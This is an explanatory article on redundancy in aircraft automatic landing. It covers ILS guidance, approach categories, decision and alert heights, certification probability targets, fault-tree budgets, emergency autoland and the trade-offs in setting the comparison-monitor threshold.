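# Fail-passive and fail-operational redundancy in automatic landing, and whether learned systems can support the same argument

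## Automatic landing and the last 200 feet

In an automatic landing, or autoland, the autopilot flies the aircraft through the approach, the flare (raising the nose just above the runway to slow the descent) and touchdown. Some systems also steer the aircraft along the runway afterwards. Airlines use autoland mainly in fog, when the crew cannot see well enough to land by hand, but crews also practise it in clear weather. The pilots watch the instruments throughout and can disconnect the autopilot.

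If an autopilot fails at 30,000 feet, the crew has minutes to respond, but at 50 feet they have only a few seconds, and in fog they may see little outside. Regulators still accepted autoland because engineers designed systems that detect their own faults. After a fault, a *fail-passive* system disconnects without upsetting the aircraft and the pilot takes over. A *fail-operational* system completes the landing on the equipment that still works. The designers supported both with calculations that dangerous failures would be extremely rare. Whether a similar argument can cover components trained on data, such as a neural network that locates the runway in a camera image, depends on what supports the argument, starting with how a conventional system lands an aeroplane.

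### From the radio beams to the runway

The instrument landing system (ILS) guides the aircraft with two radio transmitters. The localizer, whose antenna stands beyond the far end of the runway, gives left-right guidance. The glideslope transmitter stands beside the runway, about 1,000 feet in from the near end, and gives up-down guidance along a path that normally slopes at 3 degrees. Each transmitter sends two overlapping patterns, one carrying a 90 Hz tone and the other a 150 Hz tone, and a receiver on the aircraft compares their strength. If the tones are equally strong, the aircraft is on the intended line. If one is stronger, the difference gives the direction and size of the error. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to correct the error, while an automatic throttle holds the speed.

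The beams fan out from their antennas, so the same angular error amounts to fewer feet as the aircraft gets closer. The navigator J. E. D. Williams called this the "homing quality" of a radio beam, and the Royal Institute of Navigation's *Presidential Address* (1989) took up the phrase. But the aircraft also has less room to correct an error. At 140 knots, a course correction that needs ten seconds uses about 2,400 feet. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft at a height of 200 feet has enough room, with some 3,800 feet to go before the path meets the runway, but at 100 feet it has only 1,900. Both the ground and airborne guidance equipment therefore have to be more accurate at lower heights.

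The glideslope cannot guide the final part of the landing, because its path runs straight into the runway and an aircraft that followed it to the end would touch down at its full rate of descent. Early autoland systems stopped using the glideslope signal at around 200 feet and held their established descent. Height then comes from the radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground below the aircraft. It measures the distance to whatever is directly underneath, so uneven terrain before the runway can rule out automatic landings there.

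At about 50 feet the autopilot begins the flare. It raises the nose, the automatic throttle reduces the engines to idle, and the rate of descent falls. In a crosswind the aircraft approaches with its nose pointed partly into the wind, so it has to swing into line with the runway before the wheels touch. The aim is to land in the touchdown zone, normally the first 3,000 feet of usable runway.

After touchdown, the aircraft begins its ground roll, or rollout. The localizer antenna is still straight ahead, so a system with automatic rollout can use its signal to steer with the rudder. The rudder becomes less effective as the aircraft slows, and in many aircraft the pilot takes over and steers with the nose wheel. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) treats the rollout as finished when the aircraft reaches a safe taxi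 speed, around 30 knots.

Other aircraft and vehicles near the antennas can reflect and distort the beams, so controllers keep those areas clear and space arrivals further apart. During the long fog of December 2006, these measures cut Heathrow's landing rate from about 60 an hour to about 30, although most of the airlines had autoland.

### Categories, decision height and alert height

Regulators grade approaches by how low the aircraft may descend before the crew must have a visual reference, and by the expected visibility. They express visibility as runway visual range (RVR), the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights. Instruments beside the runway measure RVR, and the slanted view from a descending cockpit can be better or worse.

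| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft or higher | at least 1,800 ft (550 m) |
| II | below 200 ft, but at least 100 ft | at least 1,000 ft (300 m) |
| III | below 100 ft, or none | below 1,000 ft (300 m) |
| *formerly IIIa* | below 100 ft, or none | at least 600 ft (175 m); older rules had 700 ft (200 m) |
| *formerly IIIb* | below 50 ft, or none | below the IIIa limit, but at least 50 m |
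| *formerly IIIc* | none | no limit |

The labels IIIa, IIIb and IIIc still appear in older documents and most histories. The FAA removed the definitions in 2011 and no longer uses them to certify aircraft or approve operators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air transport, has since dropped them too, and the Airbus slides *ICAO WACAF Workshop LVO* show the three-way table with the word "OLD" beside it. In the United States, an approval now depends on the aircraft, the crew and the approach equipment at that runway, and the most restrictive sets the limit. A crew qualified for an RVR of 300 feet still needs 600 feet if the aircraft is approved only for 600.

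**Decision height** is the height at which the pilot must go around, meaning break off the landing and climb away, unless the required visual reference is in view. Airbus' *Getting to Grips with Category II and III Operations* (2001) gives the European requirement of the time as three consecutive lights for Category II and IIIa, and a single centreline light for IIIb. The purpose of the visual check also changes with height. At a Category II decision height of 100 feet, the crew should see enough to land by hand. At 50 feet in Category III, the view need only confirm that the aircraft will land in the touchdown zone. Some fail-operational aircraft use a decision height of 15 or 20 feet, when the flare is well under way and the pilot is mostly judging whether visibility will be good enough to steer on the ground.

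**Alert height** concerns the state of the equipment, regardless of what the pilot can see, and applies only to fail-operational systems. If a required redundant part fails above the alert height, the crew abandons the approach or, where the rules allow it, continues to a higher decision height. If the part fails below the alert height, the landing goes ahead. *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, states that such a failure "would be ignored and the approach continued". The FAA is a little less strict and does not require operators to write procedures that oblige the crew to continue.

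The two regulators also set different limits on alert height. EASA requires at least 100 feet and does not normally accept more than 300. The FAA has operators choose a figure at or below 200 feet, with 50 as the usual minimum. Airbus set it at 100 feet for the A320 family and 200 for the larger A330 and A340. In each case, the accepted risk is that after a failure below the alert height, the aircraft relies on its remaining systems without a backup, but only for as long as it takes to reach the runway.

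### How little time there is

That time is easy to work out. A speed of 140 knots is about 236 feet per second. On a 3-degree path the rate of descent is this speed multiplied by the sine of 3 degrees:

236 × 0.0523 ≈ 12.4 feet per second

At that rate, and assuming still air and a constant descent, the aircraft descends the last 200 feet in about 16 seconds, the last 100 in about 8, and the last 50 in about 4. The flare adds a few seconds to the last 50 feet because it slows the descent. Airbus estimates that in Category III the pilots see the runway lights only about five seconds before touchdown.

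For ordinary approaches, a single autopilot with no internal checking was good enough. If it went wrong at 1,000 feet, the pilot would feel the aircraft pitch or roll, disconnect the autopilot or overpower it through the controls, and fly on by hand. Because safety rested on the pilot, it was enough to show that a competent person could deal with an autopilot failure, without having to show that such failures would hardly ever happen.

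This stops working nearer the ground. Designers worry most about the *hardover*, in which a failed autopilot drives a control surface to its limit. Suppose a pilot needs three seconds to notice the fault, recognise it and take control. At the normal rate of descent, the aircraft drops 37 feet in that time, which leaves 163 feet if the fault occurs at 200 feet but only 13 if it occurs at 50. A hardover that pushes the nose down makes the aircraft descend faster, so even less height remains.

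An aircraft keeps sinking briefly after the pilot calls for full power, so in a go-around from very low down, the wheels may touch the runway before the aircraft climbs. Both regulators allow for this. EASA expects manufacturers to measure the height lost, typically with about ten go-arounds in flight, supplemented by simulation.

Fog reduces the view a pilot needs to land by hand, and regulators do not quite agree on how much remains. The FAA states that the lowest visibilities it permits with a fail-passive system are "not sufficient for an unguided, visual landing". It calls for a go-around if the system fails, though the pilot may continue if that seems safer. EASA describes the visibility limit as one that lets the pilot land manually, at an acceptable level of safety, if the system fails below decision height. On either account the pilot remains part of the safety case for a fail-passive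 landing, but the regulators disagree about which manoeuvre the pilot can be relied on to perform.

### Lanes, channels and two ways to fail

Manufacturers have never used "channel", "lane" and "system" consistently, and the meanings overlap. This section needs only four terms.

A **lane** is one path of sensing and computing that produces a control command. For example, a localizer receiver feeds a computer, which calculates that the aircraft should bank two degrees to the left. A lane on its own cannot detect that its output is wrong. If the receiver drifts, the computer will process the false signal correctly and command the aircraft to fly off the centreline.

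A **channel** is an autopilot able to control the aircraft. It may contain a single lane, or two lanes that check each other. Suppose two lanes in one channel both calculate how far to move the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. One lane calculates one degree up and the other eight degrees down. A *comparison monitor* disconnects the channel when the two results differ by more than a set threshold, without needing to establish which lane was right.

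A system is **fail-passive** if, after a fault, it disconnects without a significant change of trim, path or attitude, and the pilot must take over. Trim is the setting at which the aircraft flies steadily with no force on the controls. If one computer in the two-lane channel described above fails at 120 feet, the commands diverge and the monitor disconnects the autopilot before the elevator has moved far. The aircraft is still pointing the same way and descending at the same rate, a warning sounds, and the pilot goes around. Provided the pilot reacts, the only consequence is that the aircraft does not land on that approach. According to EASA, a fail-passive system usually has either one autopilot with automatic monitors or two autopilots with an automatic comparison between them.

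A system is **fail-operational** if, after a first fault below the alert height, it still completes the landing automatically. One design runs three autopilots in parallel. If one begins to command a steep bank at 80 feet while the other two command wings level, the system disconnects it, and the remaining two flare and land the aircraft. Another design uses two channels that each monitor themselves, so that if one drops out, the other continues the landing. Among British airliners of the 1960s, the Hawker Siddeley Trident used three parallel channels and the Vickers VC10 used two self-monitoring ones.

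Once three autopilots are reduced to two, a second disagreement leaves no majority, so the two can only disconnect. A fail-operational system that has used up its spare is therefore fail-passive, and EASA defines it that way.

The FAA allows landings in lower visibility with a fail-operational system than with a fail-passive one. A fail-passive landing system requires a runway visual range of at least 600 feet in the touchdown zone, the least that lets a pilot at a decision height of 50 feet verify where the aircraft will land. If the system is fail-operational for both landing and rollout, the minimum falls to 300 feet. The landing itself would then need no outside view, but the crew needs the 300 feet of visibility to slow down, find the turn-off and taxi.

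### From the first experiments to passengers in fog

In 1945 and 1946 the British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) at two airfields in Suffolk. Taylor (1945) explained in *Automatic Blind Landing* that the unit would put automatic landing ahead of further improvements to approach aids because general use of ILS would already make bad-weather landings much easier. Localizers at the time were too inaccurate close to the ground, so BLEU at first laid a mile-long cable down each side of the runway for a detector in the aircraft to follow. BLEU demonstrated the complete system in July 1950 and had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958.

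These landings used a single channel with no backup. In *Blind Landing*, the unit's superintendent, Charnley (1959), reported much better results than pilots achieved landing by hand in good visibility. Charnley wrote that the outstanding problem for civil use was safety and reliability. The necessary accuracy had largely been achieved by 1959, some thirteen years before British regulators let the Trident carry passengers into Category III fog. Part of that time went into developing better localizer antennas, which removed the need for the cables, and much of the rest went into adding redundancy and deciding how rare a failure had to be. The British authorities settled on no more than one accident in ten million landings.

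American officials had preferred to keep the pilot flying, with better aids. In 1961 the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to BLEU's new base at Bedford to try the automatic system, and came to support it. Automatic landing did not reach airline passengers for some time. In *Fog Landings for Airliners*, Stewart described an experimental Varsity landing itself at London Airport in 1963 on a day when fog and snow had stopped the airlines, and complained that little of the work had reached the ordinary user.

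The Trident was designed from the outset for eventual automatic landing, according to *Automatic Landing* (1964), an article in the journal *Aircraft Engineering*. On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident flew from Paris to Heathrow and landed in fair weather, with the autopilot handling the flare while a pilot kept the aircraft straight by hand. Many accounts call this the first automatic landing with passengers, but it was only partly automatic. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a column in the same journal the following month, reports that 80 passengers experienced the "Autoflare" landing, which used a two-channel system that the British regulator had approved a week earlier.

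Fully automatic touchdowns with passengers came in 1967. A detailed chronology in *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum, lists a Pan American Boeing 727 at New York that February and a Trident at Heathrow in May. Automatic landings in real fog came later, and the French were the first to make them. Sources differ on when the French authorities approved the Sud Aviation Caravelle for Category IIIa. The usual date is 28 December 1968, but Airbus gives November 1968 and the forum chronology gives 2 March 1967. The date of the first landing in those conditions on a commercial flight is not disputed. An Air Inter Caravelle made it on 9 January 1969, with an RVR of 200 metres and a cloud base of 20 metres.

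If the same chronology is right, the Caravelle landed automatically with a single-channel autopilot, helped by its low wing loading and gentle flare. A single channel can be fail-passive if it has a way to check itself. The Trident had three channels so that it could land in worse weather. British European Airways received Category IIIa approval for the fleet in 1972, with a decision height of 12 feet, and Category IIIb approval in 1975. By 1980, Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service.

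## How safe an automatic landing has to be

The Air Registration Board, which oversaw the airworthiness of British airliners until 1972, set a limit on fatal accidents and left designers to work out how often equipment could fail. The risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing had to be less than one in ten million, according to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*. An airline making 100,000 automatic landings a year, with exactly that risk on each landing, would expect one fatal accident a century.

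### Where one in ten million came from

By the usual account, the Board started from the safety record of human pilots. Airliners in the 1950s had roughly one fatal landing accident per million landings, and the Board asked for automatic systems to be ten times safer. There were good reasons for a margin, whatever weight the Board gave to each. The accident statistics were rough, and a target equal to the average would have left no room for errors in the calculation. Automatic landing was also optional, since an airline facing fog at Heathrow could divert or cancel the flight, so the alternative to an automatic landing in fog was usually a manual landing somewhere clearer.

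It is less clear who first proposed the figure. *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) cites a paper on the equipment reliability that automatic landing would need, which Howard and G. S. Bishop gave to one of the Board's committees in March 1960. They may well have supplied the reasoning, but the citation alone does not show that they proposed the figure.

According to *Autolanding and Safety* (1968), the Board's requirements for blind landing were still technical notes and working drafts rather than formal regulations, because it was reluctant to set arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

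The Board's target for the landing alone, 0.1 fatal accidents per million landings, was strict even compared with what airliners later achieved over whole flights. Howard wrote in 1992 that the fatal accident rate of the world's large jets had hardly improved for more than 15 years. The "barrier" in his paper's title is a rate of about one in a million. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reported 0.3 fatal accidents per million flights for large British passenger and cargo aeroplanes between 2000 and 2009, from all causes and in all phases of flight.

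A short calculation shows what this meant for equipment. The last 200 feet take about 16 seconds, or 0.0044 hours. Suppose an aircraft has one autopilot, any failure in that time is fatal, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The autopilot's failure rate can then be at most:

0.0000001 ÷ 0.0044 ≈ 0.000023 per hour

That is one failure in about 44,000 hours, or five years of continuous running. Elliott Brothers, which built the VC10's autopilot, used two monitored channels instead. According to Lumsden, this lowered the reliability required of each autopilot to a practical level. The company also isolated the channels from each other, because a fault common to both would have removed the benefit of having two.

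### From one manoeuvre to every system

Automatic landing was one of the first uses of aircraft equipment for which engineers had to work out how reliable individual parts must be from a tolerable accident rate. Howard (1980), in *Progress in the use of automatic flight controls in safety critical applications*, described how powerful automatic controls had required new safety assessment techniques as well as new designs. The British and French applied numerical targets to all of Concorde's systems, and the European airworthiness code later did the same for other airliners. The relevant US rule for airliners is section 25.1309, and the FAA published its guidance on it, AC 25.1309-1, in 1982.

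The best-known number in this guidance is one in a billion per flight hour, the limit for any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft. Regulators explain it as follows. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had been occurring about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. For new designs, the regulators therefore allowed all systems together one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

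one in ten million ÷ 100 = one in a billion per flight hour

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. Its derivation also includes a rate of one in ten million, but this measures something different from the Board's target of the same size. The Board's target was a rate of fatal accidents per landing from any cause, while the rate in the guidance is for accidents per flight hour caused by any system at any point in the flight.

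In 2024 the FAA amended the rule and issued a new edition of the guidance, AC 25.1309-1B. The probability scale now matches the one in EASA's equivalent rule, CS 25.1309.

| Term | Average probability per flight hour | Worst effect permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | more than 1 in 100,000 | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or slightly reduced safety margins |
| Remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | Major: significantly more work, or significantly reduced margins |
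| Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on |
| Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |

The FAA's 1988 edition had a single band, "improbable", where the table now has "remote" and "extremely remote". The regulators say an extremely remote failure might happen a few times over the life of all aircraft of one type, and an extremely improbable one should never happen. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, one failure per ten million flight hours gives six failures, and one per billion gives 0.06.

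The rule limits the probability of a catastrophe and also forbids any single failure from causing one, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The manufacturer therefore cannot justify an unmonitored autopilot by arguing that it almost never fails.

The 2024 amendment also covers *latent faults*, which are present but undetected. If a catastrophe would take two failures, and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding another layer of protection would be impractical. It must also show that the chance of the hidden fault being present is no more than one in 1,000, and that the remaining failure is still remote when the hidden fault is present. EASA had adopted similar requirements in 2020.

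### Per landing and per flight hour

A flight normally has one landing, so converting a rate per landing into a rate per flight hour means dividing by the average length of a flight. If flights last 90 minutes, the Board's target becomes:

1 in 10 million ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1 in 15 million per flight hour

The choice of 90 minutes is a convention, and the source of a convention can be lost. Ferrell (2017), in *A different Historical Question*, reproduces a message from John Spriggs of the British air traffic company NATS. Spriggs describes a European target of 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights, which officials converted to 1.55 per 100 million flying hours by assuming 90-minute flights and rounding up. A later standard from another industry gives the average flight as 89.4 minutes, a figure obtained by dividing one published rate by the other. Spriggs wanted to challenge it but had lost the reference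 for the original 90.

Averaging over the flight also allows a higher risk per landing on longer flights. A limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes to one in a billion per landing if flights last an hour, and one in 100 million if they last ten, even though the last 200 feet are no safer after a longer flight. A rate per landing is therefore easier to interpret for a fault that matters only during landing.

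A different conversion is needed to get from the reliability of a component to the chance that it fails during a landing. Here the analyst multiplies the failure rate by the *exposure time*, the period in which the fault would matter. Take a lane that fails once in 10,000 hours. Its chance of failing in the last 200 feet is:

0.0001 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.00000044, or about 1 in 2.3 million

Averaged over a 90-minute flight, that is about one in 3.4 million per flight hour. The lane's failure rate while running is one in 10,000 per hour, more than 300 times higher. Both figures are correct and given "per hour", so a reader needs to know which one a manufacturer has used to interpret its reliability claim.

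### What the regulators ask for now

EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) contain the second issue of its specifications for automatic landing. The specifications open with a relative standard, requiring automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. For Category III approaches, EASA asks for a level of safety at least equal to the average for ordinary precision approaches, which have a decision height of 200 feet or more.

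A standard tied to the safety of manual landing becomes stricter as pilots and aircraft improve. Manual landing has become much safer since the 1950s, so this standard is not necessarily weaker than the Board's tenfold improvement. However, somebody has to decide how safe manual landing is now, and fatal landing accidents in modern airliners are too rare to give a precise figure.

EASA also requires manufacturers to show that an automatic landing is safe enough by itself, without discounting the risk because such landings are uncommon. Suppose an airline lands automatically once in 100 flights, and one automatic landing in 100,000 ends in a fatal accident. The average over all the airline's landings would be one autoland accident in ten million, which looks acceptable, but everyone on board an aircraft landing automatically in fog would face a risk 100 times greater.

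The American equivalent is the FAA's advisory circular AC 20-191, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. It cites paragraph numbers that EASA introduced in 2022, so it dates from that year or later. The circular is non-binding guidance that describes one way to meet the legal requirement, which is section 25.1309 or its counterpart for other kinds of aircraft.

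Its central clause concerns any failure, or combination of failures, that would prevent both a safe landing and a safe go-around. The FAA gives the manufacturer two options:

- show that the failure is extremely improbable, or
- show that it is extremely remote, and that the system detects it and warns the pilot in time to avoid a catastrophe.

A failure that triggers a warning is allowed to be up to 100 times more frequent than a silent one. If both occurred at their maximum allowed rates, pilots would have to save the aircraft in 99 of every 100 announced failures for these to cause no more accidents than silent ones. The FAA does not state the requirement this way, but the two limits imply about that level of performance from a pilot who may have only seconds to act.

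A second clause requires that a failure to detect and announce a dangerous malfunction be extremely improbable. If dangerous malfunctions occur once in 100,000 flight hours, for instance, the monitors can miss no more than one in 10,000 of them. The FAA lets manufacturers assess malfunctions in nominal conditions, so they do not have to combine every equipment failure with the worst wind in which the aircraft may land.

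The FAA then sets the exposure time as the average time to descend to touchdown, from 100 feet for a fail-passive system (about 8 seconds, plus the flare) and from 200 feet for a fail-operational system (about 16 seconds). The FAA does not give its reasons in the circular, but 200 feet is also the greatest alert height it allows. For the same hardware, the shorter period roughly halves the calculated chance of failure.

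Starting the clock at 100 or 200 feet would be misleading if it left out faults that were already there, so the FAA requires manufacturers to include them. Suppose the monitor on the lane above fails silently once in 100,000 hours, and technicians test it every 500 hours. On an average landing, the last test was 250 hours ago, and the chance that the monitor is dead is 1 in 400. The chance that it is dead *and* the lane fails in the last 200 feet is:

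1/400 × 1/2,300,000 ≈ 1 in 900 million landings

With 90-minute flights, that is about one in 1.4 billion per flight hour, which meets the limit for an extremely improbable event. The design would still fail the 2024 rule, because 1 in 400 exceeds its limit of 1 in 1,000. If the system tested its monitor at the start of every 90-minute flight, the chance that the monitor had failed by landing would drop to about 1 in 67,000. Test intervals are therefore part of the safety argument, and EASA expects manufacturers to state in the flight or maintenance manual any interval their calculations depend on.

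The FAA also still uses the Board's old figure in one part of its guidance. For faults that affect only low-speed steering after touchdown, it accepts the wheels leaving the runway no more than once in ten million landings.

### Sharing out the total

Analysts use a fault tree to work out how reliable parts such as the radio receiver and the rudder actuator must be to meet a limit on fatal accidents. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to its possible causes. Analysts add the probabilities of rare causes when any one of them would be enough, and multiply the probabilities of faults that have to coincide, provided the faults are independent.

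The ground equipment is an example of how the shares work. For landings with no decision height, EASA assumes an instrument landing system with an integrity of 1 − (0.5 × 10⁻⁹), which means the chance of undetected false guidance is one in two billion. ICAO's standards apply this figure to the localizer and the glideslope separately, for any one landing. If false guidance is always fatal, the two together account for one accident in a billion landings, which is 1% of the Board's total.

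EASA assumes that the ground signal is lost much more often, about twice in a million. A lost signal is less dangerous because the aircraft's equipment detects the loss, and EASA requires the automatic go-around to keep working without the signal.

The following budget is an illustration and does not come from any manufacturer. The frequencies are based on current limits, converted where necessary by assuming a 90-minute flight. The number of aircraft failures in each row and the fatal shares are assumptions.

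| Cause | Occurrences per billion landings | Assumed fatal share | Fatal accidents per billion landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False guidance from the ground | 1 | all | 1 |
| Loss of the ground signal | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 10 |
| Touchdown outside the limits with nothing broken | 4,100 | 1 in 100 | 41 |
| Ten kinds of silent failure in the aircraft | 15 | all | 15 |
| One kind of announced failure in the aircraft | 150 | 1 in 10 | 15 |
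| **Total** | | | **82** |

The Board's target allows 100 fatal accidents per billion landings, so this imaginary aircraft passes. But that result depends heavily on the third column, for which there is much less evidence than for component failure rates. If one bad touchdown in 40 were fatal instead of one in 100, that row alone would use up the whole allowance. The list could also be incomplete, and the sum leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of, however often it occurs.

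The safety of a fail-passive system depends heavily on the pilot. Regulators allow such a system to disconnect close to the ground in about one in 1,000 approaches. To stay within one fatal accident in ten million approaches, the crew could fatally mishandle no more than one in 10,000 of those disconnections, even if nothing else caused an accident.

### When there is no able pilot

The alternative to an airline autoland is a trained crew who could land somewhere else, whereas emergency autoland is for an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. The American avionics company Garmin developed an emergency system for small aircraft, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on the single-engined Piper M600. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan by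 radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It navigates by satellite and needs no instrument landing system on the ground.

If nobody else on board can fly, the alternative to using the system is almost certainly a fatal crash. A system that worked only nine times out of ten would still save most of the people who needed it. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flights and the system fails in one emergency landing out of 100. The combined risk is:

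1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million flights

This is a tenth of the Board's limit. In routine use, a system that failed one landing in 100 would exceed that limit by a factor of 100,000.

The calculation multiplies the chance of failure by how often the system is used, which EASA forbids for ordinary autoland. It is reasonable here because the passengers have no safer option when the system is used. This reasoning depends on the FAA's restriction of the system to emergencies. If owners began to rely on the system when deciding whether an unwell pilot should fly, emergencies would become more common and the calculated risk would rise.

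In other respects, having no pilot able to take over makes the safety argument harder. The FAA tolerates more frequent failures in an airline system if a warning lets the pilot step in, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. An emergency system may also go unused for years, so a latent fault has a long time to develop. Regular testing therefore matters even more than it does for a monitor that works on every flight.

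The strictest requirement applies when the pilot is well, because the system could take over unnecessarily on any flight, however rare real emergencies are. The probability of a false activation that the pilot could not override would have to stay within the ordinary limits for a dangerous failure. Garmin's system lets the pilot cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button, so most false activations are only a nuisance. The ordinary limits are looser for small aircraft than for airliners. For the simplest single-engined piston aeroplanes, the FAA's guidance has accepted a catastrophic failure rate of one in a million per flight hour.

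The system first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers came down safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system engaged automatically after the cabin lost pressure. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they chose to leave the system in control while they monitored it. They could have taken over if the landing had gone wrong.

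## Fail-passive systems: detecting a fault and handing back to the pilot

A fail-passive autopilot must detect a fault early and then disconnect without upsetting the aircraft. A duplex system, which has two lanes and a comparison monitor, is a simple way to do both.

### One fault from start to finish

Suppose an aircraft is descending through 120 feet on a duplex autopilot. Each lane has its own receivers, radio altimeter and computer, and each computer calculates many times a second how far the elevator should move. Both are commanding about one degree up. Lane A's command drives the elevator motor, while lane B's goes only to the monitor. Then a fault in lane A sends its command towards eight degrees down.

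1. The monitor subtracts one command from the other. The result was close to zero before the fault, and now it grows.
2. When the difference passes the threshold, a timer starts. If the difference shrinks again within a set time, perhaps a fifth of a second, the timer resets and nothing else happens.
3. If the difference lasts, the monitor releases the clutch between the motor and the elevator. Neither lane can now move the controls.
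4. A horn sounds and a red light comes on. The aircraft carries on in almost the same attitude and at almost the same rate of descent.
5. The pilot takes the controls and goes around, or lands by hand if the view is good enough.

Step 4 depends on trim. If the autopilot has been holding the elevator against a steady force, the nose will jump up or down when the clutch opens. To prevent this, a separate trim system adjusts the tailplane during the approach, so the elevator motor has almost no steady load to hold.

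The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1977) defined a fail-passive system by conditions that should hold after any single failure. The aircraft should not move significantly off its path or sink below the glideslope. Disconnection should not leave it so far out of trim that the pilot has difficulty controlling it. The pilot should also be able to readily notice anything the system does, from the movement of the controls or from a display. This last condition covers an autopilot that fails without an obvious sign. The aircraft may fly straight on for several seconds, and a crew who think the autopilot is still following the beam will not correct the aircraft's path. The FAA also required an immediate warning sound and a warning light.

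Manufacturers sometimes design the autopilot to put the aircraft out of trim on purpose. At about 400 feet, the Boeing 737's autopilot adds substantial nose-up trim, which helps with the flare and with a go-around. If the autopilot disconnects below that height, the pilot has to push forward on the control column to stop the nose rising, though this is safer than having the nose drop.

### Why both lanes disconnect

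In the example, the monitor disconnected both lanes, although lane B was working perfectly. The monitor measured only the difference between the two commands, which would have been the same if lane A had been right and lane B had failed in the opposite direction. Moderate errors in both lanes could also have produced that difference.

Some faults can be traced to one lane. A receiver may lose power, a computer may fail its self-test, or a height reading may suddenly jump by 500 feet. Designers check for such faults where they can. But a receiver that has drifted by half a degree still produces a believable signal, so checks within its lane don't detect the fault. Choosing a lane at random would keep the faulty one half the time, so the system disconnects both.

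The comparison also cannot detect an error that the lanes share. If both receivers follow the same distorted beam, their commands agree and the difference stays near zero. If the monitor itself has failed, it will not disconnect the autopilot, however far apart the lanes drift.

### Setting the threshold

Healthy lanes never agree exactly, because no two receivers or altimeters are identical and a gust may reach one sensor slightly before another. If the threshold is too tight, these differences will sometimes exceed it and the autopilot will disconnect even though nothing is broken. Engineers call these *nuisance disconnects*, and the VC10's autopilots were prone to them.

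Despite its harmless-sounding name, a nuisance disconnect at 40 feet in fog gives the pilot the same task as a real fault.

A simple model shows how the threshold affects the rate. Suppose the error in each healthy lane follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, and the two errors are independent. The variances of independent errors add up, so the difference between the lanes has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2σ, or about 1.41σ. A threshold of 6σ is therefore only 4.24 standard deviations of the difference:

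6σ ÷ 1.41σ ≈ 4.24

A Gaussian variable goes beyond that, in one direction or the other, about twice in 100,000 independent samples.

Airlines care about the rate per approach. An aircraft takes about 8 seconds to get from a decision height of 50 feet to touchdown, including the flare. Suppose the errors change quickly enough to give five independent samples a second, or 40 in all. Suppose also that the lanes compare the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, with σ equal to 3 feet. The last column shows roughly how far a slowly drifting lane could move the aircraft sideways before the monitor reacted.

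| Threshold | False alarms per sample | Nuisance disconnects below 50 ft | Sideways error before disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 4 in 10,000 | 1 approach in 60 | 15 ft |
| 6σ | 2 in 100,000 | 1 approach in 1,100 | 18 ft |
| 7σ | 7 in 10 million | 1 approach in 34,000 | 21 ft |
| 8σ | 1.5 in 100 million | 1 approach in 1.6 million | 24 ft |

Widening the threshold from 6σ to 7σ cuts nuisance disconnects by a factor of 30, with a penalty of only 3 feet. On these figures, a wide threshold looks like a good trade-off.

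Real errors do not follow a single Gaussian distribution. An aircraft taxiing near the localizer antenna, for example, may briefly disturb the signal. Suppose that conditions are disturbed in one sample out of 1,000, and that σ doubles in those samples. At a threshold of 7σ, the rate of nuisance disconnects rises from one approach in 34,000 to about one in 1,800, and the disturbed samples cause nearly all of them. A calculation based on σ measured in undisturbed conditions would miss this increase.

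The timer can also reduce nuisance disconnects. With a 5σ threshold, waiting for two successive samples beyond the limit would cut the rate of nuisance disconnects from one approach in 60 to about one in 155,000. This works for brief, random spikes but much less well for a gust that lasts a second, because the gust would push five samples in a row past the threshold.

Waiting also gives a violent fault more time to act. Suppose a hardover accelerates the aircraft downwards at a tenth of gravity, or 3.2 feet per second per second. After half a second, the aircraft is 0.4 feet too low and sinking 1.6 feet per second too fast. After two seconds, it is 6.4 feet too low and sinking 6.4 feet per second too fast, a 50% increase in its rate of descent. Four times the delay gives sixteen times the displacement, so the delay matters more than the exact threshold for a hardover, but less for a slow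 drift.

### Once in a thousand approaches

Two rules that accompany EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) limit how tight or loose the fault-detection threshold can be. A fail-passive system must not lose its ability to land automatically below the decision height more than once in 1,000 approaches, which discourages a tight threshold. It must also detect and neutralise any failure that is not extremely remote before the failure significantly affects trim, flight path or attitude, which discourages a loose one. If no threshold satisfies both rules, the designer needs more accurate sensors, which reduce σ so that the same deviation in feet equals more standard deviations.

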